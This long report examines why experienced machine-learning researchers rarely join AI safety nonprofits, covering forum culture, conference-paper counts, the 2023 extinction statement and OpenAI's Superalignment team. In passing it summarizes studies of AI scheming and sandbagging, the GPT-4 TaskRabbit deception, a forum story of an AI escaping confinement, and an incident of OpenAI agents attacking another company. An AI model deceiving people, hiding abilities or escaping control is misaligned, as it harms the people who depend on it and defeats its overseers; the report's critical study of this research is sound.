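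The institute could learn more by comparing its own records of applications before and after a change in one of its employment terms. If it raised the £145,000 salary ceiling and changed nothing else, a jump in applications from experienced people would be good evidence that pay had deterred them. The September 2026 dispute over model access offers a rougher test of whether access affects applications, since salaries stayed the same. But Leung announced her departure that month, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, so a change in applications could have had several causes.

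## LessWrong, effective altruism and the distance from mainstream machine learning

A researcher could accept the risk, the salary and the job security and still not want to work for an AI safety organization because of the people associated with it. Most experienced practitioners trained in universities or companies, and many judge each other by conference papers. But much of alignment research developed on internet forums, among people who often had the same friends, funders and housemates.

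This distance could keep practitioners away because some know the community and dislike it, while others have never come across it. An introduction would help with the unfamiliarity but could make the dislike worse.

### A field that grew up on forums

Transformer traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He reached many readers through LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, and through a Harry Potter fan fiction. Many prominent researchers credit his writing with drawing them into the field. The network around the forum, known as the rationalist community, overlaps with effective altruism, whose donors were among the first to fund work on AI risk.

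A few academics took up AI safety early. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2003 about a machine that makes paperclips even when doing so harms everyone, and Stuart Russell founded a research centre on safe AI at Berkeley in 2016. But much of the discussion took place on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

On these forums, a researcher can post an essay without a referee's approval, and readers vote on it and criticize it in public comments. To become a member of the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators don't consider a job in alignment sufficient, so even a professor with 20 years of publications might have to start by writing posts.

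Regular readers also developed their own vocabulary, including instrumental convergence, the term that most of the experts in Field's survey had never heard.

According to Transformer, nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same office or at a frontier lab. Some people in rationalist and effective altruist circles live with, date and talk online only to each other. These ties help small organizations share information and find staff, but an outsider who takes a job at one may feel she is joining a social circle as well as an employer.

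### How the field looked to academics

David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment researchers and others worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

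A newcomer to LessWrong or effective altruism hears that a catastrophe may be coming, that a small group saw it first, and that she should change her career because of it. This argument may be correct, but a busy scientist may leave before evaluating it.

In the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger, who works on alignment himself, described a type of story that people used to tell on LessWrong. An AI that may answer only one yes-or-no question a day studies the rounding errors in its own hardware, infers from them what the outside world is like, and finds a way to escape. The storytellers don't know how intelligent a future system will be, so they assume it has no limits. Krueger said that many people object to this assumption. The story may sound like magic to an engineer who has spent years trying to get useful information out of noisy data.

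Krueger has also written that arguments with hidden assumptions lead established researchers to see LessWrong users as being on "mount stupid", the stage of learning at which people know little but are very confident.

Other readers don't engage. One forum member who showed LessWrong articles to people in machine learning reported that some had never heard of the author and assumed journals had reasons for rejecting such work. Others couldn't judge an article because it wasn't tied closely enough to code or mathematics. These readers saw no reason to spend time looking for mistakes.

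Conference papers would have reached more of these people. In a 2023 forum post, *Publish or perish*, Krueger urged safety researchers to write them. According to Transformer, he reported that researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons for not writing them: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

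The second reason suggests that the shortage partly sustains itself. A field with few experienced researchers has few people who know how to write for conferences, so its work stays on forums, where other experienced researchers are unlikely to see it.

### Complaints from language researchers

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes what happened when safety researchers began studying the inner workings of language models, a subject academics already studied. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, had been publishing on it since at least 2016. They started a dedicated workshop in 2018, and their main conference gave the subject its own track in 2020.

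That same year, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term mechanistic interpretability for research that tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into steps a person can follow. He worked on image models, where most other researchers were doing something quite different, so a new name made sense. In 2021, his group switched to language models. The newcomers who followed often came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning, and many joined because they worried about existential risk. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed.

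When the two groups did meet, the language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods. One such method is activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes. A popular beginners' guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020.

Ignoring earlier work can also lead to bad science. Language researchers had long used probes, small models for reading a particular fact, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's internal state. They found that a badly designed probe could appear to find more information in random numbers than in a trained network. Anyone who adopted probes without knowing this could easily have reported a false result.

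A language researcher who had done such work for ten years might well hesitate to join people who had never read it. But Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with real discoveries and with the energy, money and students that made the subject popular. By 2024, the two groups were speaking at some of the same meetings, and many language researchers had started to call their own work mechanistic. Other machine-learning researchers also fail to cite earlier work, and one commenter on *Publish or perish* observed that the field in general is bad at it.

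### The comparison with ape language

The most detailed criticism of the field's experiments comes from 12 researchers at an AI safety organization, the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), examines research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want.

They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which her keepers took as evidence of creative language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and that Nim's longest "sentences" were mostly repeated demands for food. Funding for ape-language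 research then collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the scheming studies. In one anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberately hiding abilities, the experimenters told models to give wrong answers and the models did so, which one would also expect from a system that follows instructions.

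As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had yet gone through formal peer review. They noted that many of these studies came from a small, overlapping set of people in a "tight-knit community" that already expected very powerful AI soon. People with that expectation could easily read too much into an odd result, and colleagues who shared it might not notice.

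Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously. They acknowledged that the field was good at sharing data and code and that more studies were using control groups. Their paper came out a year before OpenAI's agents attacked another company, an incident that didn't depend on a scenario written to provoke bad behaviour.

An experienced experimentalist who reads this criticism might decide that the field's standards are too low for her and drop out at step three. Or she might notice that the field needs people to design controls and test rival explanations, which she already does for a living.

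### Which readings researchers preferred

If forum culture puts researchers off, they should react worse to the forum community's favourite texts than to texts by other machine-learning researchers. Gates and colleagues tested something close to this in a small pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*. They randomly chose about 28 researchers who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021 and gave them all the same eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

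| Overall place | Introduction | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* | First four posts of a blog series |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates, on researchers' views of AI | 48 minutes of a talk |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | Article |
| 4–5 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Article |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Article |
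| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | Talk |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | Article |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, on power-seeking AI | 37 minutes of a talk |

Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell were established machine-learning researchers. Cotra and Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy. Gates and colleagues thought highly of the three lowest-ranked introductions and noted that effective altruists tended to like them too.

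In their written answers, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates's talk did much better than Carlsmith's despite being 11 minutes longer, so length doesn't explain the ranking. Gates reported what other AI researchers thought, which was close to what participants had asked for.

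The study can't separate style from content, though. Most of the technical texts were written by machine-learning researchers for their peers, and a commenter pointed out that Cotra's and Carlsmith's texts may have been the most direct about existential risk. Those two also got the lowest scores for agreement. Some participants may therefore have disliked the conclusion itself, and would have disliked it just as much if Steinhardt had written it.

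The sample was small, everyone read the texts in the same order, and the researchers had included one of their own talks. Participants didn't report whether any text had changed their minds. Readers could enjoy a gentle introduction without becoming more worried, or become interested in problems that have little to do with catastrophe. Still, the result is consistent with the requests for concrete technical problems in Gates's earlier interviews.

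### The case for forums

Safety researchers had good reasons to build their own institutions. Few academics wanted to work on alignment in the 2000s, and Transformer reports that American federal agencies still had little interest in funding it in 2025. People who thought the problem was urgent could post on a forum without waiting for a university department to take an interest.

Posting on a forum is also faster than publishing at a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the newest models have changed. One commenter on *Publish or perish* who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought the forum was far better than a journal, because experts discuss blog posts in public but journal articles in private. Another thought that preparing work for a conference could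 halve how much useful research some people did.

Peer review in machine learning has serious problems of its own. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have used ChatGPT to write their reviews that the ICML conference publicly condemned the practice. Some safety researchers have also argued against publishing at all, because a discovery about how models work could help others build more dangerous ones.

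Speed is a weaker argument for forum posts than it seems, because mainstream researchers can also publish quickly by posting preprints. These appear within days and still include the method, results and references to earlier work that other scientists expect. *Lessons from a Chimp* was also a preprint. A commenter who supported Krueger and writes for both journals and forums warned that reviewers would quickly reject much forum work because it repeats research the writer hasn't heard of. Forum readers are unlikely to notice the repetition when most of them have the same background.

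A reader who replied to Transformer claimed that most MATS fellows now publish at a main conference and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS. If so, the separation that Saphra and Wiegreffe described has shrunk a lot since 2023, though a professor who formed her opinion of the field in 2019 may not know this.

### Looking for a lost applicant

In 2022, unfamiliarity with AI safety could have kept far more researchers from applying than dislike of its community. In Gates's interviews that year, 59% of the researchers had not heard of AI alignment. Even if half of the rest disliked the people involved, that would be only about 20% of the sample. Dislike may matter more now that AI risk is constantly in the news.

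Direct evidence that culture stopped a qualified person from applying is very hard to find. The nearest case is a second-hand account from an academic who works on alignment. He described an economist who posted a theoretical paper on LessWrong, where commenters attacked its assumptions and ignored the theory. The economist asked the academic what the point of taking part was and, as far as the academic knows, never worked on alignment again. A LessWrong administrator doubted this account, which nobody can check because the academic wouldn't identify the economist. The economist was also not a machine-learning practitioner and, as far as anyone has said, was not looking for a job.

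The academic similarly complains that people from LessWrong treated his framework for analysing alignment as a failed solution to it, and he has kept his distance from the community since. The administrator answered that the forum had discussed the idea in more than 100 posts and that the academic had never posted there to correct the misunderstanding. The academic still does alignment research at a university.

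The other critics, Krueger, Saphra and Summerfield, all work on alignment, interpretability or AI safety, so their objections evidently didn't drive them out of the subject either. Anyone put off completely would have no reason to write a paper about it.

Distaste can also fade. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* includes an account by someone who used to feel "a slight distaste for it all" and thought Yudkowsky seemed rather crazy. After looking more closely, the writer became convinced that far too few people were working on the problem.

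Dislike of the community was not among the main reasons people gave Gates for staying out of alignment research, though some may have been too polite to mention it to an interviewer who had just presented the community's arguments. No one is known to have surveyed experienced practitioners about whether culture kept them from applying, so nearly all the evidence that it did is anecdotal. The papers by Saphra and Wiegreffe and by Summerfield and colleagues are solid evidence about how safety researchers work, and the pilot study is modest evidence about what other researchers like to read, but none of them includes data on people's decisions about jobs.

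An employer could cheaply measure part of the effect by sending a few hundred conference authors one of two messages, chosen at random, about the same vacancy. One would describe the work as a machine-learning problem and cite conference papers, and the other would use the forums' vocabulary and cite forum posts. A large difference in replies would show that presentation matters, but the test would miss people who recognize the employer's name and ignore both messages.

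Culture has one advantage over disbelief as an explanation, because it could affect junior and senior researchers differently. A student who grew up reading LessWrong may want a job at a safety organization partly because of the people there. She has no earlier papers for newcomers to overlook and little reputation to lose. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a Cornell professor who noticed in 2024 that the people most excited about mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet started a doctorate. The culture that puts off senior language researchers may therefore help fill the fellowships with the juniors they would have supervised.

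## The 2023 extinction statement and the academic standing of safety research

A researcher who has nothing against the people in AI safety may still worry that a job there would hurt her standing among her peers, which she depends on for her next grant, promotion or job offer. If her colleagues see safety research as eccentric, moving into it could damage her career, and she would drop out at step four.

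The low-prestige explanation is easier to test than most because the field's standing has changed a lot in a few years. If low prestige was the main obstacle, hiring experienced practitioners should have become much easier since 2023.

### The statement and its signatories

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat possible human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion. The organizers evidently thought that some researchers were worried but kept quiet.

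More than 350 people signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. People who wrote the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence, deep learning and reinforcement learning also signed. A machine-learning professor who considered the risk a fringe concern was now disagreeing with people whose books she probably taught from.

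Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the statement, and neither did Meta's other leaders.

Signing the one-sentence statement also takes far less commitment than changing jobs. Bengio did both, founding the safety nonprofit LawZero in 2025, but he is a poor guide to what others might do because his reputation was secure wherever he worked. An associate professor with a few well-regarded papers could lose much of her reputation by making the same move.

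### The position before 2023

In 2019, nine of the 2,701 papers accepted by three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, were about AI safety. The count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which uses a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems and how they could go wrong.

Some safety research appeared instead in workshops, side events whose papers usually count for less in a career. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) described one she co-organized that year to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. Academics could take part without declaring any view about extinction, and the programme covered fairness and methods for coping with unfamiliar conditions as well as reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well.

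A mid-career researcher who switched to alignment in those years would have received little credit for it. Before promoting someone, universities usually ask established people in the candidate's subfield to assess her, and a subfield with nine papers a year had few such people. Most of her colleagues would have considered the subject fringe, as Krueger recalled. She also couldn't have assured her doctoral students that employers would value what they learned from her.

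She could avoid much of this by choosing her topic carefully. A paper on making image classifiers harder to fool was respectable mainstream work even if its author worried about superintelligence.

### Safety's share of conference papers

Papers at leading conferences matter a great deal to a machine-learning career, so the share about safety is a reasonable measure of the subject's standing. Two recent counts used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers the three conferences above. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, as part of a critique of how rarely safety research deals with racism.

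| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | Not covered |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 8.3% (without NeurIPS) | Not covered |

In the first count, the number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place. The two counts agree closely, but they could share the same mistakes because they cover many of the same papers, use DeepSeek models, and sort papers into nearly the same four categories.

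The timing fits the idea that the statement made a difference, but ChatGPT, released six months earlier, could have had much the same effect on these figures. The statement appeared after the submission deadlines for all the 2023 papers at the three conferences, so the first papers it could have influenced came out in 2024, when safety's share nearly tripled. ChatGPT had also given researchers a new kind of system to study and, in some cases, a new reason to worry.

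In the AI Impacts surveys, support for safety research was about the same in 2023 as in 2022. The statement may have made it easier for researchers to act on a view many already held, but it does not seem to have persuaded many others.

### Which papers count as safety

Safety research has no agreed definition. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls the term a "fuzzy catch-all". Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that the term's meaning had widened from existential risks to include problems such as bias, a change that some people in the field welcomed and others criticized.

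The count of safety papers can therefore rise even if researchers' interests stay the same. Suppose a professor spent 2019 studying how small changes to a photograph make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. By 2025, like much of the profession, she has moved to language models, and she studies jailbreaks, prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safeguards. Under Silva's rules, her old papers count as reliability research and her new ones as safety, though both are about how to fool a model. The rules divide privacy research in a similar way. A method for training a model without exposing personal data counts as ethics, but an attack that extracts such data from a large language model counts as safety.

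Relabelling can't explain the whole increase. Research on attacks and defences of this kind makes up about a quarter of the papers counted in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. Even if half of the 2026 papers shouldn't have been counted, safety's share would still be more than 12 times what it was in 2019.

Broader definitions give a different trend:

| What counts | Where | Share of papers |
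|---|---|---|
| Safety of highly capable AI | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| "Responsible AI", including privacy, fairness, transparency and safety | AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | About 8%, flat from 2019 to 2025 |
| Anything that helps AI work as intended without side effects | AI research worldwide with English abstracts | About 2% in 2017–2022 and in 2018–2023 |

The figures in the second row come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review. Those in the third come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown project. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes robustness, explainability and bias but leaves out most privacy research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, also from ETO, uses this definition and counts about 45,000 safety articles published from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number roughly quadrupled, but AI research as a whole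 grew so fast that safety's share hardly changed.

The broad counts are weak evidence that safety has gained no ground. Stanford HAI counted 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025, whereas the supposedly narrower count found 744 at just three of those six. Stanford HAI searched for keywords, which probably missed safety papers that don't use the expected words and put many interpretability papers under transparency. Even so, its count of security and safety papers nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, when the narrow counts also jumped. Silva also found that ethics research roughly kept its share while safety grew, so their combined share must have grown. The ETO figures don't contradict this, because they end in 2023, before most of the growth.

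The narrow definition is more useful for recruitment, since safety organizations mostly want people for that kind of work, but it still includes a lot of work that few of them do. Silva found only 28 papers out of 2,182 on the four subjects closest to catastrophic risk: scheming, biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy. The other narrow count found 101 out of 2,328, so the result depends heavily on the classifier, but even the higher figure is only 4%. An interpretability researcher can now build an ordinary academic career on safety, but someone who joined METR to test models for dangerous capabilities could point to far fewer papers like her own.

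### Who writes the new papers

Most of the growth has come from outside the organizations trying to hire. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organization, programme or funder. In 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found such a link for 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available. Even allowing for the estimated 10% of links that the method misses, at least four in five of the new papers evidently came from people with no known tie to the field's institutions.

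The 2023 extinction statement is good evidence that mainstream researchers no longer avoid AI safety, but not that they have started working on it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 78% of the 20,690 authors appeared on only one. Many of these were presumably students or occasional collaborators, but the figure suggests that a typical author contributes to one such paper and then returns to other work, or hasn't yet had time to write a second.

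Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations in their network were within safety or within ethics. A senior fairness researcher is therefore unlikely to have written papers with anyone in safety. If she moved, her standing may be of limited use because few people there would know her work.

Many of the new authors may also live far from the vacancies. Stanford HAI counted 812 responsible-AI papers from China in 2025 and 394 from the United States. A year earlier, the counts were 322 for China and 788 for the United States, and a change this sudden may partly reflect how papers were assigned to countries. If the counts are even roughly right, much of the recent growth comes from researchers who would need a visa, and perhaps a new working language, to take a job in Berkeley or London.

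### Awards, posts, grants and official reports

Other evidence of academic standing is scarcer but supports the same conclusion. In 2024, ICML gave one of its best-paper awards to a study of whether debates between AI models help a less capable judge reach the right answer. In 2025, ICLR gave an outstanding-paper award to a study of why a chatbot's safety training is easy to undo. Both would count as safety research under almost any definition. AAAI, another large conference, ran a special track on safe and robust AI in early 2023, before the statement, and one on AI alignment in 2025.

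Faculty posts are harder to track, because a university can hire an alignment researcher as an ordinary professor of computer science. Saphra was about to become a professor at Boston University when she told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in academia. One appointment is weak evidence, and her research would also have qualified her for a post in language processing.

Britain's £27 million Alignment Project gives academics a respectable source of government funding for safety research, but in 2025 American federal agencies still showed little interest in supporting such work.

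Governments have also given the subject official standing. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence for policymakers. Its 2026 edition covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting to agree on research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of frontier labs and government institutes, contributed to the resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus. Its steering committee included professors from Berkeley and Tsinghua.

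Both documents define safety broadly. The Singapore priorities include loss of control over AI, child abuse images and the mental health of chatbot users. A researcher in almost any part of machine learning could find her subject among them. This breadth makes safety look respectable, but it doesn't give her a reason to change employers.

If low prestige had been the main obstacle, this much improvement should have made hiring noticeably easier. Yet MATS still found a lack of senior supervisors when it interviewed employers in late 2025, and METR still couldn't fill its posts in the summer of 2026. Demand has also grown, so employers may be hiring more experienced people than in 2022 and still running short, which can't be ruled out without figures on applications by seniority. Still, low prestige looks more like one obstacle among several than the main one.

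### The rise in MATS applications

Interest in AI safety has grown among juniors. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose similarly, about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025.

A junior researcher risks much less by entering the field, because she can return to her degree if a fellowship goes badly and may also leave with a conventional academic credential. MATS was the lead organization on 48 of the conference papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, more than any other. A NeurIPS paper can transform the prospects of a student who has none but does little for a professor who already has many.

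Many of the juniors drawn in by the field's new standing will eventually become experienced. Someone who began a doctorate in the autumn of 2023 might finish in 2028 or 2029 and have several years of professional experience by the early 2030s. Higher prestige could therefore greatly ease the shortage even if no established researchers switched fields. This would be of little help to employers who expect the most dangerous systems before then.

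### Labs, universities and nonprofits

Some researchers think prestige now belongs mainly to the labs that own the most capable models. Krueger told Transformer that many people feel they have to work in industry to study such models, and that research without access to them can seem less relevant. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, far beyond any university's means. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, written with Bharat Chandar, Frazier (2026) describes friends and colleagues leaving prestigious universities for the labs, where staff use models months ahead of the public ones. If this view is right, most nonprofits are in a weak position because they have neither a lab's models nor a university's reputation.

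A fair amount of evidence contradicts it. Access varies within the labs, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics do. Universities also publish most of the research. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024 and uses the broad definition, Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua with 588, while Google is seventh with 363. In the narrow conference count, staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on at most 232 of about 2,300 papers, or about 10%.

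Citations are a better measure of prestige than the number of papers, and the labs look stronger by that measure. Google's safety articles averaged about 200 citations each, and Carnegie Mellon's about 90. A few famous papers may account for part of the difference. Conference counts may also understate the labs' influence because, as Adam Gleave of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI pointed out, people have usually seen the big papers online before the conference.

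However, lab researchers can't always publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble avoided some projects. This is a serious drawback for scientists whose reputations rest on published work, and a nonprofit or university can offer them more freedom. A nonprofit can also become famous without producing many conference papers, as METR did with its chart.

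The higher academic standing of safety research may even reduce applications from professors. In 2019, a professor who wanted to work on alignment might have felt she had to leave her department to find colleagues who took it seriously. In 2026, she can stay, recruit keen students, publish at NeurIPS and apply to the Alignment Project for funding. She would contribute research and train some junior researchers, but safety organizations would still need someone to run their teams.

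## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the pull of frontier-lab safety jobs

Practitioners who do safety research at a university or take a safety job at a frontier lab don't fill the vacancies at METR and Redwood Research. The labs offer a good deal besides money, so the shortage of applicants may come less from a lack of interest in safety than from where interested people choose to work.

If the labs do attract these people first, researchers who become unhappy at one lab should tend to move to another lab rather than to a nonprofit. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year, is a well-documented test of this.

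### The appeal to machine-learning experts

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Developers mostly aligned chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, so OpenAI expected it to fail with a system that understood far more than the raters did.

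OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then running it on a vast amount of computing power. The team would have to train this system on tasks too hard for people to judge, so other AI systems would help evaluate its work. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. To test its methods, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that the methods caught them. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

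Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised them 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years. The first members came from OpenAI's existing alignment team and other teams in the company.

The announcement described the problem as fundamentally one of machine learning. It also appealed to people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment, telling them that "this is your time to make the switch". OpenAI offered the concrete problem and the incentive that conference authors had asked Gates for, along with a lab's pay and a famous scientist as a boss.

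OpenAI is not known to have published how many machine-learning experts answered its call to join the Superalignment team. When the team ended ten months after that call, it had about 25 members besides its leaders, presumably including much of the old alignment team. So the call can't have brought in many newcomers who stayed, although OpenAI may not have wanted to hire more.

### The missing compute

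OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of its compute, according to about six people familiar with the team's work who spoke anonymously to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The team's compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. The team published experiments in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

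The compute promise was also vague. The team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team, but a researcher who had joined for the compute would still have been unable to run her experiments.

Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of the sources agreed and said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure its share of compute. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Altman and OpenAI's president,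 Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

A safety team's access to a lab's compute can therefore depend on the support of one senior manager. A nonprofit has far less compute, but its researchers don't have to compete with a product team for it.

### Where the researchers went

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members within the company, so staying was the easiest course for most of them. Some moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

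Others left over the following months. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, said that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI and only about 16 remained by August. This group was wider than Superalignment. He described the departures as people "individually giving up". Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, but *Exodus at OpenAI* names eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike.

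Several of them were working for other AI companies two years later. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov were at Anthropic in July 2026, and John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, was chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Pavel Izmailov, who had left OpenAI by May 2024, also went to Anthropic to work on ways to supervise highly capable models. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

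This is consistent with labs attracting such people more strongly than nonprofits do. Someone who resigns because her employer won't give her enough chips will probably look for one that will. However, the July 2026 employers come from signatures on an open letter by AI company staff, so anyone who had joined a nonprofit would be missing. Kokotajlo did start one, the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. The list therefore shows that some prominent leavers chose another lab, but not what proportion did.

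### What a lab offers besides pay

*We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) makes the case for joining the Google DeepMind team that works on existential risk from AI. Team members can use frontier models and a lot of compute, and they have information about how the company produced those models. A researcher at a nonprofit may be able to query a new model but usually can't find out what data it learned from or retrain it with one thing changed. This is a serious handicap for research into why a model behaves as it does.

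Farquhar and Shah also promise excellent colleagues and strong support from the company's leaders. Recruitment posts commonly make these claims, and Superalignment's members had heard something similar in 2023. The claim about colleagues is easier to believe, because a newcomer can look up who works there. Good colleagues matter even to an experienced practitioner. At a nonprofit with eight staff, she may be the only one who has ever trained a large model, so nobody can check her work or teach her anything about it.

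The change in how she sees herself is smaller too. Farquhar and Shah describe the job as "member of technical staff", a title that hundreds of engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic also use, whatever they work on. She would still be a machine-learning researcher at a well-known company, and she wouldn't have to explain to her parents or former colleagues what her employer does. If safety work didn't suit her, she could ask for a transfer.

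A practitioner's beliefs about AI still matter at a frontier lab. Farquhar and Shah want people who accept that AI as capable as humans may come soon, that it may pose an existential risk, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. A practitioner who doesn't accept that AI may pose an existential risk would fit in no better there than at a nonprofit.

### How many people the labs employ on safety

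No major lab publishes how many people it employs on safety, and the labs declined to tell Olson when she asked. She turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for staff doing safety-related work. Her March 2026 column, as published in Mint, reports 373 such staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

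Glass.ai's count could be too high or too low. It included people on temporary fellowships and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and may not be employees. It also included people working on ordinary product problems, such as keeping chatbots from worsening a user's mental illness. But it would miss a researcher with a generic title and a sparse LinkedIn page. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the figures were too low, and Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" its number, but none of them provided an alternative figure.

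The teams are far smaller under a stricter definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the source of the estimate that about 600 people did technical safety work that year, includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. It counts 30 people at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, and 85 in total when Anthropic is included. These figures are partly guesses from what each lab had published, and one reader thought that Google DeepMind's team alone had more than 40 people.

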